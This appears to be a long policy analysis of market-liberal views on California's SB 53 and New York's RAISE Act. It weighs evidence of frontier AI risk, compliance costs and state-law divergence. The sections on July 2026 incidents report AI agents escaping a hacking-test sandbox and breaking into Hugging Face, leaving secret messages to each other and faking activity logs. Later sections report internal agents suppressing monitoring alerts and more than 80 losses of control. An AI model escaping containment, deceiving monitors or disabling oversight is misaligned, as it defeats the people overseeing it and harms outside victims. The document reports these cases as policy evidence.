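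*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, published in 2024 by the industry group Chamber of Progress, made a different free-speech argument. It called SB 1047 a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, because code counts as speech and the bill could stop its release. It also cited Rinehart, who had called the bill "probably illegal". The argument does not work against SB 53, which does not forbid releasing a model. It might have a little force against New York's filing requirement, because filing is a condition of developing or deploying a model there.

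A successful challenge might leave part of these laws standing. Sokhansanj and Arnold focus mainly on what companies must tell the public, but companies give incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state in confidence. If a court struck down only the public disclosure requirements, the laws would inform officials about frontier AI but not the public. Ball and Kokotajlo had argued for disclosure partly to prevent that.

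### Objections to a pure disclosure law

A critic could still object on several grounds to a law that required only publication and incident reports and did not even oblige a company to follow its own framework.

- The law singles out the makers of one technology, while Thierer and others want general rules about harmful conduct. Making the duty lighter reduces the cost but leaves the special treatment in place.
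- It has to draw a line somewhere, and capable models will fall below it. RAISE as passed tried to catch cheaper models by covering some that developers had trained on a frontier model's outputs, but neither final law has such a clause. The findings in SB 53 admit that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. The Alliance for the Future saw no good reason to exempt developers because they spent less, but that would support a broader law as easily as no law.
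- It may produce documents without producing safety. Frazier expected developers to write ever-longer test reports that amounted to "accountability theatre", and a law whose only product is documents depends entirely on their being useful.
- The state can punish a company that has injured nobody. This is also true of a company that fails to file its accounts, so the objection is strongest for people who think the law should act only after harm.
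- It compels speech. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so Ball's federal draft and Omaar's preferred federal version of SB 53 could face the same challenge.

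## Is the danger proven enough to justify special duties?

Supporters of a law that only requires publication still need a reason to single out AI developers, and the reason they give is the chance of a catastrophe. In his October 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball based his case for modest action on evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. Reasoning models, which had improved quickly since SB 1047's veto, had helped change his mind. Other market-liberal analysts considered the danger speculative, or much like that from earlier tools.

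### What to do when nobody knows the risk

Thierer holds that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, according to a summary in the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. In his 2025 comments to a House committee, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, he applies the same principle to lawmaking, arguing that legislators should learn before they regulate.

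Part of the disagreement is over how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 billion of damage, roughly the minimum in SB 53's definition. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If published safety plans cut the chance by a tenth, they would save an average of $100,000 a year, which would barely cover the legal fees. But if the chance is one in 100 and the damage is $100 billion, the same law would save $100 million a year. Nobody knows which pair of numbers is closer to the truth.

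In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute warns against "Pascal's mugging", the mistake of letting a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweigh everything else. The worry is reasonable, because anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. It counts for more against a burdensome rule, such as a release ban, than against a less burdensome one.

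The argument for disclosure is that it also improves knowledge of the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's expert group, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. It therefore favours measures that produce evidence, including disclosure. On this reasoning, a disclosure law could be worth having even if the danger proves small, because the disclosures would help to show that it is small.

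If legislators pass a transparency law to find out whether a danger is real, the law should lapse or change once they know, but Ball's federal draft makes the disclosure duties permanent. Waiting for a demonstrated harm also has a weakness, because outsiders can test the models that companies release but not those they use only internally. The companies Thierer would leave alone may therefore hold some of the proof he asks for.

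Both sides could use the standard that Bommasani and colleagues call marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with earlier tools such as search engines. They would still disagree about what counts as evidence of that added danger. Bommasani and colleagues accept simulations, tests and theory as well as past harms, and point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. AI forecasts are less reliable than this comparison suggests, because no theory predicts a model's effects as well as physics predicts an explosion. Ball thinks evidence of dangerous capabilities is enough to justify a light duty. Thierer's test seems to require a more specific threat, though not an actual disaster.

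### Chilson's case against superintelligence

Neil Chilson made the most detailed sceptical argument in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason on 31 January 2026. The article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers "grow" AI systems through training and so cannot fully specify their goals. They say a system far more intelligent than people would pursue goals that differ from ours, and would kill us when we got in its way. They want governments to stop AI research, restrict possession of advanced chips and, if necessary, bomb data centres that break the rules.

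Chilson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes its conclusion. They define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which he argues makes anything intelligent enough a danger by definition. Chilson separates the two abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. Language models predict the next element in a sequence. Companies build agents on top of them, but he says the parts that set goals and make plans use conventional techniques that people can understand.

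Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their online material that good prediction sometimes requires action, such as running an experiment. Chilson answers that this shows only that a passive system will predict some things badly. A weather model that can run experiments still cannot control the weather.

His other argument comes from the market-liberal tradition. Markets also predict and steer, and they have made people richer even though nobody fully understands or controls them. Complex systems can correct themselves. A superintelligent system would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to what it does, and there may be no shortcut for forecasting some of them accurately. It would therefore face some of the same limits as a human central planner.

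The point about definitions is sound, but it does not show that companies won't build systems that both predict and steer. Chilson's description of agents was also doubtful when he wrote it. Seven months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had described agents that could interpret and interact with complex digital environments on their own, and models that exploited loopholes in the goals their developers had set. They called these effects "currently benign". The complexity argument is a good reason to doubt that a machine could control everything, but a program could shut down hospitals without predicting how society would respond.

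Chilson's argument does not apply to most of SB 53. He ends by calling for "thoughtful governance" of real risks, including cybersecurity and misuse, which Ball also cites and which make up much of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A reader could agree with the whole review and still want developers to publish safety frameworks, though Chilson does not say whether he would. He also fears that talk of extinction will persuade people to hand control of AI to governments and incumbent firms, but a disclosure law hands over much less control than the research ban he opposes.

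### Biological weapons

When Ball wrote his October 2025 essay, much of the evidence of biological risk came from tests of what models knew. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies were judging their own products, and Anthropic's failure to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

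A randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in 2026, tested whether help from AI models released by mid-2025 improved their work in a biology laboratory. The models produced no significant gain on the trial's main measure.

This result counts against half of Ball's premise as he stated it, because the trial used models from about the time he was writing. It also fits Rinehart's view that materials are the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. Manual laboratory skill may be another obstacle that chatbots do little to remove.

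A trial of this size can miss a real effect when success is rare, so the result does not prove that the models gave no help. If 4 of 75 people finished a hard task without AI and 8 of 75 finished it with AI, the success rate would have doubled, but the difference could easily be chance. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who may gain more from the same advice. For now, the evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work is weak, and the evidence on cyberattacks is considerably stronger.

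### Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous to release generally because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities without human direction, including previously unknown flaws in decades-old code.

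Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, guessed that it was "probably not as bad as they say", though he admitted he had not used the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had joined the repair effort, and that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called bank leaders to an urgent meeting. These responses are indirect evidence of the danger, but the companies and officials had much less to gain than Anthropic from overstating the model's abilities.

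Ball, who was still at the foundation, rejected the sceptics' view in Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, published on 4 May. Previously only elite specialists could find flaws of this kind and combine them into a working attack, and Mythos made much of that work cheaper. This answers the claim that AI is no different from other tools, because a technology can create a serious new risk by making an old crime much cheaper. Ball also responded to the objection that most attackers rely on tricking people, for instance with fake emails, by arguing that they do so partly because finding software flaws has been slow and expensive.

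He did not conclude that Mythos made the world less safe overall, since software companies would use it almost entirely for defence and foreign governments might already have been exploiting some of the flaws it found. The evidence that the model can find vulnerabilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its net effect on safety, which depends on who gets it first and how quickly people install patches.

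Mythos led Ball to favor stronger precautions. The previous October, he had expected common-law liability, alongside disclosure, to work well for a few years. He now wrote that Trump's officials had "systematically underrated" catastrophic risk, and that neither markets nor liability law handle this type of risk well. A court cannot make a careless company pay more than it has. He started from the premise that developers should not release models like Mythos to the public as soon as they finish training them.

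Ball proposed that, for the following months, federal agencies set a threshold for unacceptable risk in one area, the ability to find software vulnerabilities. Companies could release models below the threshold without delay. The threshold could never be lower than the ability of the best model whose weights anyone in the world could download, and it would rise whenever such models improved. This rule applies the idea of marginal risk, because withholding a model does little good if criminals can already get one that is just as good at hacking. The rule is much narrower than SB 1047's unreasonable-risk ban and would give developers a measurable limit, but it would still restrict releases, which Ball's federal draft had not proposed.

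He remained wary of giving government permanent control over releases. Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them for spying or attack, which gives them a reason to hoard models like Mythos. In the longer term, he preferred to have private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, verify companies' safety claims. He disclosed that he was affiliated with Fathom, a group that has worked on legislation to create such bodies.

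The government's response gave market liberals a new reason to prefer written law. The White House refused Anthropic's request to give Mythos to more companies, although Ball could find no legal authority for the refusal. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him calling this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Ball had spent two years warning about state regulation, but in his May essay he ranked this regime below the Biden administration's approach and well below the transparency laws of California and New York, which now seemed to him more restrained.

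Federal control then tightened. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Ball was "fairly confident" this was a mistake and called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a related public model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that the department's order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

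Ball joined OpenAI that month to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he did his later writing while employed by a company that these rules affect. He marked Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* as not representing OpenAI's views, and complained in it that the government now appeared to be limiting OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 to a few companies. He had made the same complaint about Anthropic's model before he changed jobs, so the new job does not explain it.

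Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, wrote on 15 July that Mythos had "altered the calculus". He was describing a change in how government treated AI companies. They used to train, test and release models freely, and now they had to satisfy standards that officials devised in secret and enforced at their discretion. He did not withdraw his 2025 view that the model is the wrong place to intervene, and his objection to secret standards would hold whether or not Mythos was dangerous.

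James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, changed his position least. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) thought that for public policy it no longer mattered whether Anthropic had exaggerated. He thought Mythos had changed the political debate but not "the right answer". His title suggests that he accepts some form of reporting but rejects a requirement for official permission. Market liberals could take that position before April without settling how dangerous the models were. The new evidence did change Ball's answer, at least for models that can find serious software flaws.

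### Agents that left their tests

The danger in the July incidents was different because no criminal was using the models. On 16 July Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). The models had escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had broken into part of Hugging Face's working systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had failed to notice an attack that lasted days.

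By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. Carelessness at OpenAI alone is therefore a poor explanation for the problem.

In 2024 Ball dismissed the idea of models committing crimes on their own as science fiction. Breaking into another company's systems would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, so there is now a real example. The incident also weakens Chilson's argument that language models cannot act in the world and that the agents built on them rest on parts people understand. OpenAI set up the test, and its agents still went where it had not intended. But a break-in during a hacking test is far less serious than the extinction scenario Chilson was disputing, and it falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

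*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, warns that inflated claims can obscure what such events show. It treats the breach as a reason to be alert, but for different reasons than OpenAI gave. A market liberal could use this reading to argue that existing law is enough. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim that knows who attacked it, and it could sue for negligence like any company harmed by a contractor's faulty equipment.

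That remedy works only if a victim notices the harm. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in Fortune (2026) that regulators should stop treating AI companies like ordinary software vendors. Laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals face oversight of their internal operations as well as their products. She wanted to begin with more transparency about how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally. Toner is not a market-liberal analyst, but her proposal is close to the one Ball and Kokotajlo made in 2024.

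The 2026 incidents are good evidence for that kind of disclosure, because the danger arose before any product reached a customer. They are weaker evidence for the laws that California and New York passed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the July breach to European regulators, and cites assessments suggesting that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. One weakness is that SB 53 requires reports of loss-of-control incidents only when they cause injury. A law meant to produce evidence about rare disasters has to collect reports of the failures that come before them, most of which will injure nobody.

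## What disclosure costs and what it has revealed

Market liberals who accepted SB 53 thought publishing safety plans would cost companies little and inform legislators and the public. The law's critics expected compliance to cost more than supporters admitted and the documents to be of little use. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and events since then allow a first test of both predictions.

### An estimate made with language models

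Among critics, Rinehart gave the most specific estimate of the compliance burden, in a June 2025 article on New York's RAISE Act. He had several leading language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart took the first-year figure to mean roughly one full-time employee.

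He gave no hourly rate, but at an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, or 0.04 to 0.11 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Each later year would cost between $56,000 and $320,000. Even if the highest estimate were ten times too low, the first year would cost about 1.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company with those duties.

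This is weak evidence. Rinehart trusted the method because, in an earlier project, he had compared language models' estimates with official ones for three AI bills. The models often came close to the official figures, though they predicted higher costs in later years. But both sets of estimates were forecasts, and the project didn't check either against the hours companies actually spent.

The models' estimates also varied widely, with the highest 2.6 times the lowest for the first year and nearly six times the lowest for later years. Rinehart thought this showed how unpredictable the law's costs would be, but it might equally show that language models are poor at estimating legal work.

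His figures are also for a different law. The draft he used required regular outside audits and set rules for testing. SB 53 does neither, but it does require a report with each new model, regular summaries of internal risks for the state, and an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers. The total cost of SB 53 could be higher or lower than his figures, but dropping the audits probably lowers it.

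Neither California nor any developer seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a company. Several developers already published safety documents, so part of the cost would exist without the law. Alex Bores made the same argument for RAISE, which he sponsored, saying it would not require many changes from what most AI companies were doing.

OpenAI's conduct is indirect evidence that the cost of disclosure is bearable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, but later backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53. A company that found the law very expensive probably wouldn't ask for more of it. But OpenAI made the request a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it had other reasons to look cooperative.

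### Costs that hours leave out

Much of a lawyer's work on SB 53 is deciding what the law means. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 checklist for company lawyers, advises them to define "discover", because the statute does not. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If staff notice strange activity in May but don't understand it until July, the deadline could depend on which month counts as the discovery. Lawyers must also work out which employees the whistleblower clause protects and which uses of a model count as deploying it.

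A large developer that makes a mistake can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Once they have shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The court may also award the employee's legal fees. One such case could cost more than Rinehart's highest estimate for the whole first year.

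Delay could cost more than either. A large developer has to publish its report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. If finishing the report delayed a product that earned a tenth of that, each week would postpone about $960,000 of revenue. This is an illustration, and no developer seems to have blamed SB 53 for a late release.

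The remaining worry is trade secrets. The law allows redactions in published documents, and it exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the statute text at Counsel Stack. The state may share these reports and summaries with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. This confidentiality limits the law's burden on developers, but the public sees much less than it might expect from a transparency law.

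### What the published frameworks show

Supporters made fairly definite predictions about SB 53's usefulness. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* described it as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into ones that outsiders could evaluate, monitor and enforce.

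There seems to be no official list of the developers that have published frameworks, nor any side-by-side comparison of their contents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which is responsible for SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, she said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

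In a July 2026 article, Bullock wrote that Elon Musk's xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that described its precautions briefly and in general terms. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could endanger humanity, so a belief that the risk is trivial is unlikely to explain the brevity. Bullock thought that competitors' frameworks were typically much more detailed, and that California had no realistic way to make xAI match them.

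Bullock's criticism is more persuasive because he supports light-touch regulation and considers SB 53's approach a good thing overall. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that a company could satisfy the law while saying very little, and his example confirms this. It also weakens the hope that publicity would shame companies into writing better plans. Even so, the public can see from xAI's thin document that the company explains less about its precautions than its rivals do.

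Bullock preferred the approach of the draft Great American AI Act, which would let the US Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks. That could fix the xAI problem, but a federal official would then decide whether a company's framework contained enough. Market liberals who accepted SB 53 did so partly because it doesn't require that judgement.

Companies can also weaken a detailed framework later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. SB 53 requires companies to publish such changes but doesn't prevent them.

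### The first accusation of a broken promise

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework called for safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

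OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and expert judgement had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

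Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The California Legislature's analysis lists Encode among the groups behind SB 53, so it is not neutral. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the full framework and test results. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty for the release seems to have become public.

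The episode gives supporters some evidence, because a small group could compare a published promise with a product release and make a specific accusation within days, and the company had to explain itself in public. However, OpenAI had published a framework long before SB 53, so the law mainly added the threat of a fine. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law produces only "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, and the Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction.

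In 2024 Ball objected that SB 1047's vague standards made developers guess what a court would consider reasonable, but in this dispute OpenAI wrote the unclear passage itself and could easily have clarified it. The case also illustrates why companies have a reason to promise little. OpenAI faced this accusation because its framework linked particular safeguards to a particular risk level. It would be harder to make the same accusation against a framework as general as xAI's.

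### Whether the July attack was reportable

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Most of SB 53's definition does not fit the attack, which killed or injured nobody and did not cause anything close to $1 billion in damage. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, because the company was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters.

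That last reason is open to question. The exclusion is part of the clause on models that deceive their developer, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to evaluate hacking. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the test wasn't designed to elicit this deception. But the clause also requires that the deception show materially greater catastrophic risk, so the state's reading may still be correct. No court has ruled on this.

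Nothing public shows that OpenAI filed a report with California. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and that OpenAI had separately reported the breach to European regulators.

State Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 did not require an injury for an incident to be reportable.

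The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes another event that may fit the deception clause better. In early October OpenAI said it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The law would have required a report if the agents did this by deceiving the company, outside any test, and in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI filed one is not public.

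Large developers file summaries of internal risk with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and these are meant to cover this kind of danger too. The office receives them in confidence, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In February the office had still not released its official reporting system, and developers had to use the contact details on its website. The public does not know how many summaries have arrived or what they contain.

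If the office has received no incident reports, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether no event met the definition or companies failed to report events that did. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company's models had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. Legislators had accepted a rule that might at first produce no reports.

### How the incidents became public

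The largest disclosure of the year came from a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about safety. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state said this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

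| Episode | How the public learned of it | Position under SB 53 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The Midas Project compared the release with OpenAI's framework | Alleged breach of the framework; no known penalty | Nolan |
| Agents' takeover of a German website, May 2026 | Reuters linked OpenAI to it in September | Not covered | Mission Local |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI identified its models | Not reportable, according to the state | KQED, Mission Local |
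| Agents' breaches at Anthropic and Meta | The companies announced them | Not covered | Mission Local |
| More than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests | The attorney general's complaint | Not public for most of them | KPBS |

SB 53 didn't produce any of the incident disclosures in the table. The number in the last row comes from a company's account to the state, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

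Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, both general laws that apply to any business. The state asked for $2,500 from each defendant per proven violation, plus court orders and the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The court could count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation.

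The suit supports Thierer's view that general law can already deal with harmful conduct. Bonta used general law to seek remedies for conduct that the state's AI statute did not require anyone to report, and his investigation also produced a number that the statute had not.

But the state began investigating only after Hugging Face had noticed the attack. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages describing selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state got less information by demanding it after the event than it would have under a clear duty to report. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

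Voluntary disclosure had limits too. METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to study how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated the breach. Their findings on the agents' behaviour were still detailed.

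### Changes to the reporting rule

Several of those involved concluded that the reporting rule was too narrow. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. Later that month, The Next Web reports, OpenAI asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation. It proposed including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems.

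In September Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his expert panel recommended that companies report more kinds of incidents, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Reason Foundation had expected SB 53's reports to help legislators write better rules. Officials started to revise the rules in 2026, but the known evidence came from a victim, company announcements, journalists and outside investigators.

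People sympathetic to SB 53 have also acknowledged the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but says California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ball, a leading critic of SB 1047, served on the report's advisory group while he was at the Foundation for American Innovation.

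The public evidence so far supports the critics who predicted routine filing. Their prediction of heavy costs has less support, since the only detailed estimate suggests about one extra employee and the largest costs it omits remain hypothetical. The confidential filings may be better than the public documents, and watchdogs can now compare companies' conduct with their published frameworks.

SB 53 has revealed little about incidents, mostly because it defines them narrowly. Legislators can change that definition without telling companies how to build their models. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. If companies have reported only what the state's reading of the law requires, that summary will leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

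## Do narrow state laws stay narrow and alike?

A year after Newsom signed SB 53, he and his expert panel were already proposing to widen its reporting rule. Opponents had warned that a disclosure law would lead to heavier duties. They had also warned, as Omaar did, that other states would borrow California's idea and write it differently. Either warning could prove right without the other. If ten states copied SB 53 word for word and then all added the same yearly audit, their laws would still match but would impose heavier duties.

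### New York and California

New York offers the best evidence on whether the laws match. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in February, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) reported that even most of the legislative findings in the amended RAISE Act match SB 53's. They concluded that developers did not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had expected. Singer is not neutral, since he has defended SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, but the texts of the two laws support his conclusion.

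Phillips-Robins and Singer think Hochul probably switched to California's text because it was less likely to face industry opposition. If so, lobbying helped make the laws alike, and governors elsewhere have the same reason to copy California. New York also borrowed a clause that lets the state treat a federal rule as equivalent to its own. A company could then satisfy New York by meeting the federal rule, without Congress having to preempt state law.

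The most visible difference is the deadline for reporting an incident. A developer that discovers one on 1 March must normally tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. The definitions match, so it can send both states much the same account, but it has to write it in three days, when it may not yet know what went wrong. In its alert *From Transparency to Oversight*, the law firm Kilpatrick expects companies to design their procedures around New York's deadline. The alert also describes an audit duty that the amendments left out, but its point about the deadline still holds. Thierer's complaint that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone is accurate here, though this rule affects when a company files a report, not what model it offers.

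New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust could matter more in the long run, because it can write rules and so New York could drift away from California without another vote in its legislature. RAISE takes effect only in January 2027, so nobody can yet say how the office will use this power. The missing whistleblower clause may matter less than it seems, since New York's general whistleblower protections may already apply, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note.

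### Bills in other states

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules up to June 2026. It found that all of them involve a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce risk. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully. The most demanding proposals failed, and the ones that became law were close to what companies already did.

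The idea appeals to Republicans too. In Utah, Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

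The bills differ most over outside audits.

| Bill | Outside audits | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional; developers say whether they used outside assessors | In force since January 2026 | CSIS |
| New York RAISE as amended | Optional, as in California | In force from January 2027 | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory, every year from 2028 | Signed July 2026 | CSIS, Bullock |
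| Michigan HB 4668 | Mandatory | Not close to final approval in June 2026 | CSIS |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Optional | Under discussion in June 2026 | CSIS |
| Utah bill | Sponsor undecided | Withdrawn; due to return | Keith |

Only three of these are law, a small sample, but so far the prediction that states would write conflicting disclosure rules for frontier developers has not come true. Michigan's bill would add a second audit mandate to Illinois's, which could produce the duplicate audits that Frazier feared in 2025, but the bill has stalled.

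The prediction fits other kinds of AI and internet law better. At a conference in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, mentioned laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. A company may struggle to meet both requirements. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about one in nine) became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

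The association also estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no evidence of the cost of having both SB 53 and RAISE.

### Illinois adds audits

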